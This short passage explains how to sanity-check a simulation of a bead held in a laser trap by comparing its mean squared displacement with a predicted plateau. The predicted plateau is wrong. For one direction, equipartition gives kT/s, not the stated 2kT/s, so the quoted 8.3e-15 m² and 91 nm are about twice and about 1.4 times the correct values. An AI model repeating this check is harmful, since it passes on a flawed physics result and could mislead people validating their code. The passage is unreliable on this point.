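
A short estimate can also test the final result. The bead's average squared displacement in one direction should eventually level off at 2kT/s, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and s is the stiffness of the laser trap. At 300 kelvin and a stiffness of one millionth of a newton per metre, this is about 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ square metres, the square root of which is 91 nanometres. If the program gives 900 nanometres, it needs fixing before anyone reports the result.
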